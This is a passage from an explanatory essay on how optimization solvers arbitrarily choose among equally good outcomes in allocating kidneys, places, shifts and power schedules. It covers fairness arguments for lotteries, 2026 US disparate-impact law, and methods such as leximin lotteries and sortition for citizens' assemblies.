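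In the 2018 paper, Eldridge and colleagues compared 100 schedules for one day in PJM. The most expensive schedule cost only $28,324 more than the optimum of $29.5 million, but total payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million under the usual pricing rule. Under the relaxed rule, they were $53.7 million for every schedule. Many of the 100 schedules differed only slightly, and they may not represent all the schedules within the tolerance.

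Changing the pricing rule also creates winners and losers. In the example with fifteen plants, the price falls from $25 to $15, so each cheap plant earns $125 instead of $375, and buyers keep the difference. This transfer is larger than the one the new rule prevents between the all-or-nothing plants. But people can debate a pricing rule before a regulator adopts it, and somebody has to justify it, whereas nobody debates the order in which a solver explores its search tree. The example also exaggerates the effect on buyers. In the PJM test, average payments under the two rules differed by about 1%.

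Operators could instead pay each owner the difference between the plant's actual profit and the most it could have earned at the posted prices. Eldridge and colleagues prove that if prices are the same for every schedule, each plant would then earn the same profit under all of them. But consumers would pay some plants to stay off, and owners could understate their costs to claim more. A third option is to let owners schedule their own plants. According to Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill (2011), this can avoid some of the problems of central scheduling but is less efficient because the plants are less well coordinated.

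Researchers at US national laboratories and the University of Tennessee have since examined owners' revenues under various pricing schemes. Their *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024) says that operators often accept gaps of 0.1% or 0.001% and calls the choice among the schedules within them "random". But a solver with fixed settings could favour the same plants day after day, though its choices may look random to an owner.

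### Where compensation can and cannot work

The schedule is just as arbitrary under the relaxed pricing rule. There is no reason to run one set of four all-or-nothing plants instead of another, and reordering the file might change the result. But the owners no longer have any reason to mind. When money can fully make up for a loss, an organization may find it easier to compensate those who lose from an arbitrary choice than to find a reason for the choice.

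This is harder when people value the same thing differently. Suppose a hospital pays $80 extra for a Sunday shift. If each of five nurses would need $80 to give up her Sunday, none of them minds whom the solver picks. But a nurse who would have done it for $40 is worse off if the solver passes her over, and one who would need $200 is worse off if it picks her. The hospital could ask each nurse to name her price, but the nurses, like the owners of power plants, might gain by misstating it.

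Money can't fully compensate people for some losses. A patient who misses a transplant may die before another kidney becomes available, so the exchange's choice among tied plans matters even if it pays the patients who miss out. Similarly, if a prison can release one of two equally eligible prisoners early and a solver picks one, the other spends those months in a cell. Perhaps the state should pay that prisoner for each month, but the payment would not give the time back.

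## Whether fairness requires an equal chance among feasible outcomes

The state could at least have tossed a coin between the two prisoners. If it owed each of them a chance of early release, it wronged the one it kept in prison by simply acting on the name its solver returned. The argument for that conclusion has four premises.

1. Some people win in some acceptable outcomes and lose in others.
2. These people have equal claims to win.
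3. An organization that acts on the one outcome its solver returns gives some of them no chance.
4. When people have equal claims to something they can't all have, whoever allocates it owes them equal chances.
5. So the organization owes them a lottery.

The first premise is easy to check and often true, as it was in the kidney pools. The rest of the argument is more open to dispute.

### Claims and chances

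The philosopher John Broome's essay "Fairness" (1990) is an influential defence of equal chances. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, for Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them. Sick people have a claim to see a doctor. A cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on everyone who owns onions.

Claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Fairness concerns only the second requirement, so equal claims call for equal treatment, however little anyone gets. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away would be perfectly fair. It would also be indefensible, because fairness is one good among others and the benefit of a transplant outweighs it. With a lottery, only one patient gets the kidney, but both have the same chance of getting it. Broome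 calls that chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Piller stresses that it is second-best even as a matter of fairness.

A lottery is the wrong method when an organization can divide the good or the burden. If five nurses have equal claims to free Sundays, a single draw in January to decide who works all 52 would give them equal chances but be much less fair than a rota that shares the Sundays among them.

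Broome's theory also concerns the chances of people, not of outcomes. In the admissions example without scores, an even draw among the five feasible pairs would give A and B a 60% chance of admission each, because they each belong to three pairs. C and D each belong to two, so they would have a 40% chance. Tossing a coin between AC and BD gives all four applicants a 50% chance. If their claims are equal, the coin toss is the fairer lottery, although it never selects AB, AD or BC.

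When outcomes differ in how many people they help, giving everyone an equal chance can mean helping fewer people on average. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or two who need half each. A coin toss gives all three an equal chance and saves 1.5 lives on average instead of two. Broome's theory allows the hospital to save the two, because it weighs fairness against the good of satisfying more claims. This objection to equal chances does not apply when outcomes tie on a carefully chosen objective, because a lottery then sacrifices nothing that the objective measures.

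### Whether the claims are equal

A model with no objective doesn't measure people's claims, so a tie between feasible outcomes in that model doesn't show that their claims are equal.

Even good data may not settle whether people's claims are equal. Piller gives the example of young and old patients who need the same scarce treatment. If people have a claim to medical attention, the two groups have equal claims, but if the claim is to a reasonably long life, the young have stronger ones. A solver can apply either view, but somebody has to choose which one.

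Some parties affected by a tie may have no claim. A grid operator probably doesn't owe a power company the chance to run its plant, beyond what the market's rules promise. Jobs are a harder case. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that the best candidate has no claim to work at a company without openings, but can acquire a claim on merit once there is a vacancy.

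Even if the office's choice of AC over AB wasn't arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, it was unfair if B had as strong a claim to a place as C. Whether B has a grievance depends on whether the office owed its applicants a fair hearing on merit or was giving away places as a favour.

### If nobody knows the order

A defender of the first-feasible rule can argue that everyone has a chance. If nobody knows how the file is ordered or how the solver breaks ties, then before the run nobody has more reason to expect C to get in than B. The way a coin lands also has physical causes, but people call the toss fair because nobody can tell which side will come up, so perhaps the solver is a fair lottery too.

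People have good evidence, though, that a coin gives equal chances, whereas with a solver they only lack evidence that the chances are unequal. Rerunning the solver a few hundred times might provide that evidence. The kidney tests showed that a patient can have almost no chance even when the variables are shuffled. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, notes that contests of skill may also count as lotteries in a broad sense. A solver's search might count too, but people who had seen its results for the twins would not choose it as a lottery.

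Files are usually ordered for a reason. If the office lists applicants by date, a search that tries "admit" first favours people who heard about the course early. Sorting by surname favours the same families every year, and sorting by postcode favours a region. Suppose ten equally good applicants want five places, and the five from the north come first in the file. The search admits all five northerners, which a fair draw would do one time in 252.

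The nurses also don't stay ignorant of the outcome, because after a few rosters they all know that the same nurse will work next Sunday. With a fixed order, the other four work no Sundays all year. If the hospital instead drew lots among the five each week, the chance that a particular nurse would avoid all 52 Sundays would be (4/5)^52, or about one in 110,000.

The defender can also reply that anyone who wants fairness can add it as a constraint. The hospital can include each person's count of past Sundays worked in every new model and forbid anyone to work more than 11 in a year. The solver may then return any feasible roster, because every feasible roster is fair enough. This seems right for burdens that recur, and hospitals should probably do it.

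The reply fails for a good that can be given only once, such as a kidney. A patient's chance of getting it depends on how often the procedure returns each outcome. A constraint on a single result can only accept or reject that result, so it cannot give two patients equal chances. If it rules out one patient, the other gets the kidney, and if it allows both, the search determines who gets it.

### Differences in need and merit

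Lotteries can ignore useful information. If C would gain more from the course than B, a coin toss ignores that difference, even though the office might have discovered it by interviewing them both. This is a good reason not to draw lots too early, but it doesn't justify the first-feasible rule, which ignores the same difference and doesn't give equal chances either.

An organization can also learn from a lottery it already runs. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) treats an accepted lottery as the benchmark and uses data from random assignment to estimate a rule with better results. The rule keeps some randomness, partly to reduce what people can gain from manipulation and partly so the organization can keep learning who benefits.

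Broome would keep some randomness even when the organization knows that one claim is stronger. If exactly equal claims call for equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that a claim only slightly weaker should get no chance at all. Jain, Creel and Wilson illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a survival probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49. They propose a weighted lottery. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of person *i*'s claim, that person's chance of winning the first draw is

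*c*<sub>i</sub> / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ),

and later draws repeat this among the people who are left. The first patient would then have a 51% chance and the second 49%. *Fair by chance* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, similarly argues that each patient's chance of a therapy should match her probability score, and accepts that the therapy may then not go to those who would respond best.

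The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Suppose one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger. If the second patient wins the medicine, the first has been treated terribly, however small the second's chance was. Jain, Creel and Wilson respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

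Weighted lotteries are also difficult because they need numbers that few organizations have. With the admissions scores of 90, 80, 80 and 70, A would win the first draw 28% of the time and D 22%. If the office counted only points above a pass mark of 60, the scores would be 30, 20, 20 and 10, and the chances 37.5% and 12.5%. The ranking is the same on both scales, and the scores don't show which lottery is right. Jain, Creel and Wilson reply, correctly, that every way of allocating resources faces problems of measurement, but a ranking needs only the order of the claims, while a weighted lottery needs their ratios. This problem doesn't arise for ties, because equal claims are equal on any scale.

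Their other argument for randomizing is that scores are uncertain estimates, so an organization that always follows them makes the same mistakes about the same people. They tested this with records of people unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, imagining a program with room for a quarter of them and meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% were filled by people in that group. Drawing lots for half the places among people near the cutoff lowered the figure by only 0.8%.

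They did better by drawing lots where models disagreed. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave a place to everyone all 11 ranked in the top quarter, and held a lottery among those only some of the models ranked there. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places, and the loss was 0.2 percentage points. When they instead drew lots for the same number of places near the cutoff, the loss was 0.6 points.

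Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal trials from their argument for lotteries, because one defendant's guilt doesn't depend on anyone else's claim. That reason doesn't apply to the two prisoners, who compete for one early release.

Some critics would allow lotteries only for exact ties. Vredenburgh (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* that lotteries can be fairer than a cutoff score when many decisions rely on the same arbitrary criteria. Both sides accept lotteries for ties, so an organization with tied solutions needn't settle this dispute.

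The public may not accept a lottery among feasible outcomes. In the survey reported in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), participants strongly disliked random choice among models that disagreed, but were comfortable with using a more complex model instead. The paper suggests that people expect machine learning to find a best answer, so a lottery looks crude to them. If so, showing them that several outcomes are tied may make a lottery more acceptable.

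### The search for a less discriminatory outcome

A separate argument concerns groups and doesn't depend on equal claims. Suppose A and B live in a wealthy district and C in a poor one, and AB and AC tie at 170 on the office's scores. If the solver returns AB and stops, nobody from the poor district is admitted, although the next solution, AC, would have included C with the same total.

American law has a version of this argument. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, such as a racial group, can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the test that applied to lenders. They could keep such a practice only if it served a legitimate business need that they could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way.

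*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) observes that there are often many equally accurate predictive models for selecting people, some with more disparate impact than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that the law should require developers in areas covered by civil rights law to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models.

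Sceptics ask when such a search could ever end, since another model might always be better still. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, found no consistent answer in the law and proposed a stopping rule. A developer retrains a model repeatedly with different random choices and keeps the least discriminatory one that meets its business needs. Let *U*<sub>t</sub> be the disparity of the model it would keep after *t* attempts, *b* the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, and *c* the cost of training another model. The developer may stop when

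*b* × (expected value of *U*<sub>t</sub> − *U*<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ *c*.

If a reduction of one percentage point is worth $20,000 and another model costs $500, the developer should keep searching until the expected reduction from the next model falls below 0.025 points. The developer can't observe that expected value directly, so the paper provides an upper bound that holds with high probability. On public credit and housing datasets, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was close to zero before the tenth.

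A search through sixty models is finite, but it takes far more work than producing one. A solver can avoid repeated runs by directly minimizing the disparity among the outcomes that satisfy the constraints. Its bound then shows how much less discriminatory any other feasible outcome could be, which answers the sceptics' question exactly for the people in that file.

However, the legal risk may be greater than when a developer compares models, because the developer chooses a general rule before anyone applies. A solver that picks AC over AB because of where C lives, or C's race, is choosing between named people. In the United States, choosing by race could itself count as discrimination. An organization could reduce this risk by comparing tie-breaking rules on past data and adopting one for future use, though it would still need legal advice.

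### Where the law stands

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) reports that the order directed them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule (CFPB, 2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026, states that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact. Venable notes that lenders remain liable for intentional discrimination, including using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race. NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued to overturn the rule on October 29. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces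 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact rules in August. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the federal health department, which could matter to organizations that allocate medical care. In January, the housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate impact regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that the protection would remain in housing law but be harder to enforce, because only the courts would interpret it.

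Some states have moved the other way. New Jersey adopted a broad disparate-impact rule in December 2025. The original proposal would have required a less discriminatory alternative to be "equally effective", but the final rule dropped those words, according to the National Law Review. An alternative may therefore count even if it serves the organization's purpose slightly less well, so the rule is not limited to ties between equally effective options. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026, arguing that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious choices, which it says federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled when that report appeared. Two weeks later, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections (National Fair Housing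 Alliance, 2026).

An American organization's legal duty to look past its solver's first solution therefore depends heavily on its state and its business, but the moral argument doesn't change with the regulations. It is hard to justify not looking for an outcome that is better for an excluded group and no worse by the organization's own measure.

### Allocation multiplicity

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much of this choice organizations overlook. They call selections equally good if they give the same number of places to qualified people. For example, if 50 of 100 people qualify and a program fills 25 places, 21 of them with qualified people, there are about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> equally good selections.

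The study simulated a care program for sick patients, using data modelled on a real hospital's records. Depending on the version, patients qualified if they had at least one, two or three chronic illnesses in the following year. For each combination of this threshold and the number of places, the study ran 250 simulations with 1,000 patients each. It produced many models of nearly equal quality in four ways: using different input data, resampling the training records, shuffling their order, and altering the models' internal weights. Each model then selected the patients with the highest predictions.

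They also tried a partial lottery with a single model. With 250 places, it would give about 187 to the patients with the highest predictions and fill the rest by lottery from the next 125 patients. The table shows the results for 250 places when 32% of patients qualified.

| | All equally good selections | Many models, four methods | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a patient gets the same result in two random selections | 80% | 95–99% | 94% |
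| Lowest illness ratio found | 0.86 | 1.12–1.19 | 1.11 |
| Places that go to qualified patients | about 88% | 87–88% | 87% |

The illness ratio is the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients divided by the average among the selected White patients. A ratio above 1 means Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The ratio was above 1 for every method, even in the best selection each method found.

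Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the 320 qualified patients (32 to 96 people) were not selected by any of the models. An even draw among all the equally good selections would have given each of them about a 68% chance of being selected. Training more models was a poor substitute for a lottery because models trained on similar data tend to exclude the same people.

The comparison is too favorable to the full set of selections, however, because a hospital learns who qualified only a year later and can't draw from that set when it allocates the places. The ratio of 0.86 comes from selecting the sickest qualified patients first, which requires knowledge that nobody had at the time. With a solver's ties, by contrast, the organization can identify the tied outcomes before it acts and draw lots among them.

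A hospital could actually use the partial lottery, but its benefits were more modest. Jain and colleagues report that it reduced the share of places going to qualified patients by around 1%, though in one version the reduction was about two percentage points. Their results include exceptions to their claim that it beat all four methods on every fairness measure. With 250 places and 55% of patients qualified, for example, models built on different input data produced a slightly lower illness ratio, 1.10 against the lottery's 1.14. The lottery's ratios are also the lowest from 1,000 draws, so a hospital that draws once should expect a higher ratio.

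Equal chances and the search for a less discriminatory outcome can conflict. If the admissions office always breaks ties in favour of the poor district, C gets in and B has no chance, however often they tie. If the office's reason is that C has had fewer opportunities and so has a stronger claim, then the two were never tied, and the office should put that reason into its model, where B can see and dispute it.

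## Methods for choosing among feasible outcomes deliberately

An organization that doesn't want the search to determine which feasible outcome it gets can draw lots, add another criterion, publish a rule that singles out one outcome, or let people compare several. It should first find out who the choice affects.

### Sorting people into always, never and sometimes

Listing every solution would show whose outcome depends on which one is chosen, but a kidney exchange pool can have hundreds of thousands of optimal plans. Demeulemeester and colleagues prove that identifying these people in a group of *n* takes at most *n* + 1 runs of the solver, however many solutions there are.

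The first run finds an optimal solution and its value, *z*\*. Then, for each person, the analyst adds a constraint that reverses that person's result and runs the solver again. Suppose the first run admitted A. If the solver can still reach *z*\* with A excluded, some optimal solutions include A and others don't. If the best value is now worse than *z*\*, or no solution exists, every optimal solution includes A. For someone the first run rejected, the new constraint forces admission. If the solver can still reach *z*\*, some optimal solutions include that person; otherwise, none do. The method takes at most one run per person after the first. If there is no objective, the analyst only checks whether any feasible solution remains.

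In the admissions example with scores, suppose the first run returns AB, with a total of 170. Forcing A out lowers the best total to 160, so A always gets in. Forcing B out gives AC, which also totals 170, so B gets in only sometimes. AC includes C, whom the first run left out, so C also gets in only sometimes and needs no separate run. Forcing D in lowers the best total to 160, so D never gets in, and the check is complete after four runs.

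Looking at only a few solutions can give the wrong answer about who is always selected. Suppose P, Q and R compete for two places, and the tied outcomes are PQ, PR and QR. An analyst who collects solutions until everyone has appeared might stop after PQ and PR and wrongly conclude that P is always selected. Demeulemeester and colleagues point out that a shortcut in the earlier kidney study by Farnadi and colleagues can lead to this mistake.

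The procedure assumes that the solver finishes every run with a proof. If a run reaches its time limit first, that person's group remains unknown. A roster for 200 nurses that takes an hour to optimize could need 201 hours of computation. The later runs can go on separate computers, though, and each can stop as soon as the solver's bound shows that *z*\* cannot be reached. The same method works for near-optimal solutions if the analyst checks for a value within the tolerance instead of exactly *z*\*.

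### Four lotteries

A lottery over solutions gives each solution a probability. A person's selection probability is the total probability of the solutions that include that person. Demeulemeester and colleagues compare four rules for setting these probabilities:

- The *uniform* rule gives every solution the same probability.
- *Random serial dictatorship* runs a serial dictatorship with people in a random order, so that nobody has a fixed priority.
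- The *leximin* rule makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.
- The *Nash* rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, makes the product of everyone's selection probabilities as large as possible.

In the admissions example without scores, the uniform rule gives A and B each a 60% chance of admission and C and D each a 40% chance, because A and B each belong to three of the five pairs, while C and D each belong to two.

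Under random serial dictatorship, A comes first a quarter of the time. AB, AC and AD then remain, and whichever of B, C and D comes next gets the other place, so each pair has a probability of 1/12. The same happens when B comes first. When C comes first, only AC and BC remain, because CD is not feasible, and each has a probability of 1/8. When D comes first, AD and BD each have a probability of 1/8. In total,

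P(AB) = 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6,

P(AC) = 1/12 + 1/8 = 5/24,

and AD, BC and BD also have a probability of 5/24. A and B each get in with probability 1/6 + 5/24 + 5/24, or 58.3%, and C and D with probability 5/24 + 5/24, or 41.7%.

The leximin rule gives each applicant a 50% chance of a place. There are always two places, so the four chances add up to 200% and the lowest can't exceed 50%. An even draw between AC and BD gives all four applicants that chance. The Nash rule gives the same chances, because the product of four numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

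### Counting solutions and counting people

A uniform draw gives every outcome the same chance, but people who appear in more outcomes are more likely to be selected. In the school example, the twins appear in three of the four tied outcomes and each of the other applicants in two, so a uniform draw gives the twins a 75% chance and the others 50%. To give everyone 60%, the school would have to draw the outcome without the twins 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Demeulemeester and colleagues ask whether appearing in more outcomes can justify the twins' better chance.

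The uniform rule also depends on what counts as a separate solution. Two kidney exchange plans may treat the same patients through different swaps. A draw among plans counts that group of patients twice, so it can give a patient a different chance of treatment than a draw among sets of patients, which counts the group once.

Sometimes no lottery gives everyone the same chance. Demeulemeester and colleagues give an example with three tied outcomes: one selects only W, one selects X and Y, and one selects X and Z. X is selected whenever Y or Z is, so X's chance is the sum of theirs. The rules then differ in the chance they give W.

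| Rule | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform or leximin | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Serial dictatorship or Nash | 25% | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The disagreement grows with larger groups. Suppose one outcome selects nine people together and the only other outcome selects a tenth person alone. Leximin gives each outcome a 50% chance, while the Nash rule and random serial dictatorship give the nine a 90% chance. An organization choosing a lottery therefore has to decide how much a group's size should count.

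A lottery could give everyone exactly the same chance by sometimes leaving a place empty. In the example with W, it could leave X out half the time when X would otherwise get in, which brings everyone's chance to 33.3%. In *Fairness in Graph-theoretical Optimization Problems*, Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel prove that if any part of an acceptable selection is also acceptable, chances can be made equal without reducing the highest achievable minimum chance. But X loses a place that nobody else receives, which is hard to defend if X needs a kidney.

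### Building a lottery without listing every solution

The leximin and Nash rules can work without a full list of solutions. A lottery over at most *n* + 1 solutions can give *n* people any set of chances that a lottery over the full list can. Column generation finds suitable solutions by adding to a short list until no other solution would improve the lottery.

Suppose the office wants a leximin lottery and starts with the pairs AB, AC and AD. The best lottery over these pairs picks each with probability 1/3, so A always gets a place and B, C and D each have a 1/3 chance. The calculation also gives each person a weight, which shows whose chances limit the minimum. B, C and D each have a weight of 1/3, and A has a weight of zero.

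The solver next looks for the feasible pair with the highest total weight. Each pair on the list totals 1/3, but BC and BD total 2/3, so adding either would raise the minimum chance. If the solver returns BC, the best lottery becomes an even draw between AD and BC, which gives everyone a 1/2 chance. With a weight of 1/4 on each person, every feasible pair totals 1/2. No unlisted pair has a higher total than the listed ones, so the minimum chance is as high as possible. In larger problems, the leximin rule then fixes the chances of those whose chances cannot be raised and repeats the process for the rest.

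If the solver had returned BD instead of BC, the process would have ended with an even draw between AC and BD. The solver's tie-breaking therefore doesn't change anyone's chance, but it does determine whether A would attend the course with D or with C.

### What the lotteries cost

The table gives the average computing time for the 50 simulated kidney pools with 70 patient-donor pairs. Finding a single optimal plan took 0.03 seconds, and sorting the patients took another 1.0 seconds. The times for serial dictatorship, leximin and Nash do not include sorting time.

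| Rule | Chance for A and B | Chance for C and D | Seconds for a 70-pair pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60% | 40% | 116 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.05 |
| Leximin | 50% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Nash | 50% | 50% | 14.4 |

The uniform rule was the slowest, even though Demeulemeester and colleagues stopped the search at 1,000 solutions per pool. A truly uniform draw from hundreds of thousands of plans would have taken far longer.

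Random serial dictatorship was almost as fast as finding one plan because it can be implemented by adding bonuses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the objective for people in a random order. In every pool, the lowest chance any patient had was at least 40% of the highest minimum chance that any lottery could guarantee. It is therefore a sensible choice for an organization with little time, though leximin is better for the worst-off patient and took less than two seconds.

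The bonuses only work if the objective takes whole-number values, since otherwise they could lead the solver to choose a slightly worse plan. On a long list, some bonuses also become too small for the solver's precision. At the precision in these tests, one run can rank about 16 people, so a longer list needs several runs. The alternative is to go down the list with one run per person.

All of these rules take longer when the problem is harder. With 25 jobs to schedule on one machine, finding one optimal schedule took between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds on average, depending on how tight the due dates were. Serial dictatorship took 2.5 to 5.1 seconds, leximin 6.6 to 20.3, and Nash 24 to 142. Finding the best and worst result each person could get took another 11 to 79 seconds. The rules need those limits because a job can be slightly or very late, so its owner's result isn't simply "in" or "out".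 If a single schedule takes hours to find, column generation is probably impractical.

### Selecting citizens' assemblies

Organizers already use leximin lotteries to select citizens' assemblies, panels of residents who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. They invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2% to 5% respond. These volunteers aren't representative; college graduates, for example, are more likely to accept. Organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and accept any panel that meets them, which makes the selection a constraint problem with no objective.

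*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined how organizers had been solving the problem. The older methods added volunteers one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later, which was in effect a randomized first-feasible rule. The paper compared one widely used version with leximin on data from ten real assemblies, four of which appear in the table.

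| Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, leximin | Time for leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |
| 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% | 9 seconds |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |

In nine of the ten assemblies, the older method left somebody with almost no chance of being selected, although the quotas did not require it. Depending on the assembly, 13% to 56% of volunteers had a lower chance than the lowest that leximin gave anyone. The volunteers with the lowest chances tended to belong to several groups that had volunteered in large numbers. Their chances were low even though nobody had decided to exclude them and the method made random choices at every step.

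*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that even leximin can't make everyone's chances of selection exactly equal, because the quotas have to correct for who volunteers. If 60 women and 40 men volunteer for a panel of five women and five men, the women's average chance is 8.3% and the men's is 12.5%.

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation in the UK had used leximin to select more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers converted the lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on.

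Leximin controls each person's chance of selection but not who serves with whom. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) object that column generation produces lotteries over only a few panels, so some volunteers may almost always or almost never serve together. They tested the effect by removing the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, and checking how often the panels still met those quotas by chance. For many characteristics, the column-generation lotteries contained no panel that met the removed quotas.

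Their alternative is to draw uniformly from all valid panels. The organizers could do this by repeatedly drawing 40 volunteers at random until a panel met the quotas, but that would be far too slow. The new algorithm instead considers the volunteers one by one. It counts how many valid panels would include the next volunteer and how many would not, then adds that person with probability equal to the share that would include them. A search with 50–50 random choices does not adjust for these counts. When there are too many quotas to count with, the algorithm ignores some of them while counting, then discards any panel that breaks them.

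This worked for 78 of 86 real assemblies within 20 minutes. The eight assemblies where it failed all had at least eight quota categories. For the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, counting took about ten minutes and a single draw took another six, on a machine with 64 GB of memory.

The results confirm that drawing evenly among panels doesn't give people equal chances. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected averaged 3.4% with the uniform draw, 8.0% with leximin and 2.1% with the older method. For this reason, de Azevedo and Gölz also offer a combined method, which keeps the leximin chances and otherwise makes the lottery as random as possible. In the admissions example, the most random lottery that gives everyone a 50% chance draws AC, AD, BC and BD a quarter of the time each, so A is as likely to be chosen with C as with D. The combined method is slower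 and finished for only 48 of the 86 assemblies.

### Sampling solutions to other constraint problems

Outside citizens' assemblies, most research on drawing solutions evenly comes from software testing, where engineers want a representative sample of valid inputs or settings. *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator* (Ziat and Pépin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 that must add up to 1,000. Drawing pairs at random and discarding the invalid ones gives every solution the same chance, but only 1,001 of the 1,002,001 pairs are valid, so finding one takes about 1,000 attempts.

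Ziat and Pépin reduce the waste by first using a solver to cover the feasible set with boxes that don't overlap. The program picks a box with probability proportional to its size, then a random point inside it. If the box contains only solutions, the program keeps the point. Otherwise it checks the point against the constraints and, if the point fails, picks a box again. Smaller boxes waste fewer draws but take longer to prepare, so they are worthwhile only if the user wants many samples. An office that draws once a year might do better with the crude version, provided valid outcomes are common enough.

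Many faster programs give up exact uniformity, and some that are described as uniform aren't. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran five statistical tests on seven programs that sample solutions to true-or-false formulas. Only UniGen3 passed all five on a set of 195 formulas, most of them from real-world problems. SPUR failed four tests. Its designers had proved the algorithm uniform, but a program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

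A sampler that fails a uniformity test may have only a small bias. In one test, a uniform sampler should have returned about ten repeated solutions per formula. UniGen3 averaged 10.2, and Ermon and colleagues' 2012 method averaged 16.1. CMSGen, a SAT solver whose designers had adjusted its settings until its output looked uniform, averaged 77,232. Its median was only 32, so a minority of formulas produced most of the repeats, and a user might not know whether theirs was one of them.

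UniGen3 adds random constraints that divide the solutions into small groups, then draws from one of the groups. It returns either a nearly uniform sample or nothing. The added constraints get longer as the number of variables grows, which can make UniGen3 too slow for large problems. The comparison doesn't show how often UniGen3 is too slow, because Zeyen and colleagues left out formulas that it could not handle quickly.

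Designers can also influence which solution an ordinary solver finds first. *You-Only-Randomize-Once* (2024), a paper on generating game content, draws all the random numbers before the search and puts them first in the variable order. This shapes the statistics of the first solutions that standard SAT solvers return. That may be enough for a game, but an organization that owes people particular chances would still have to measure the chances they actually get.

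Even a perfect sampler would give A a 60% chance and C a 40% chance. For decisions about people, sampling may be most useful as a check. Before choosing a lottery, an organization can draw 1,000 solutions and count how many include each person to see whom the constraints favour.

### Secondary objectives and canonical solutions

A lottery is unnecessary if there is a good reason to prefer one tied outcome. The analyst can then solve the problem once, require the original objective to stay at or within a set tolerance of its best value, and solve again for a secondary objective. In the admissions example with scores, AB and AC tie at 170, and the office might prefer whichever of B and C has had fewer chances to study. A hospital could choose the roster that minimizes the highest number of Sundays anyone has worked that year.

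Each further criterion takes about one more solver run, so this method usually needs the least computation. It requires that people agree on the criterion and that the analyst can express it in the model. Viens and colleagues mention market fairness and pollution as secondary concerns in running a power grid. A second criterion may still leave ties, as the kidney exchanges' extra criteria did.

A canonical solution settles any remaining ties without a random draw. It is the one solution that a published rule selects, regardless of the solver used. Serial dictatorship in a fixed, published order is such a rule because it leaves only one possible set of people. If the order is A, B, C, D, the canonical solution without scores is AB, and every correct solver will select those two people.

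The rule has to refer to the exact optimum. If solvers stop within 1% of the best value without proving what that value is, the solutions still available to the first person on the list may differ from one solver to another. A canonical solution may therefore be impractical for large problems whose optimum is never proved, unless the constraints alone define what is acceptable.

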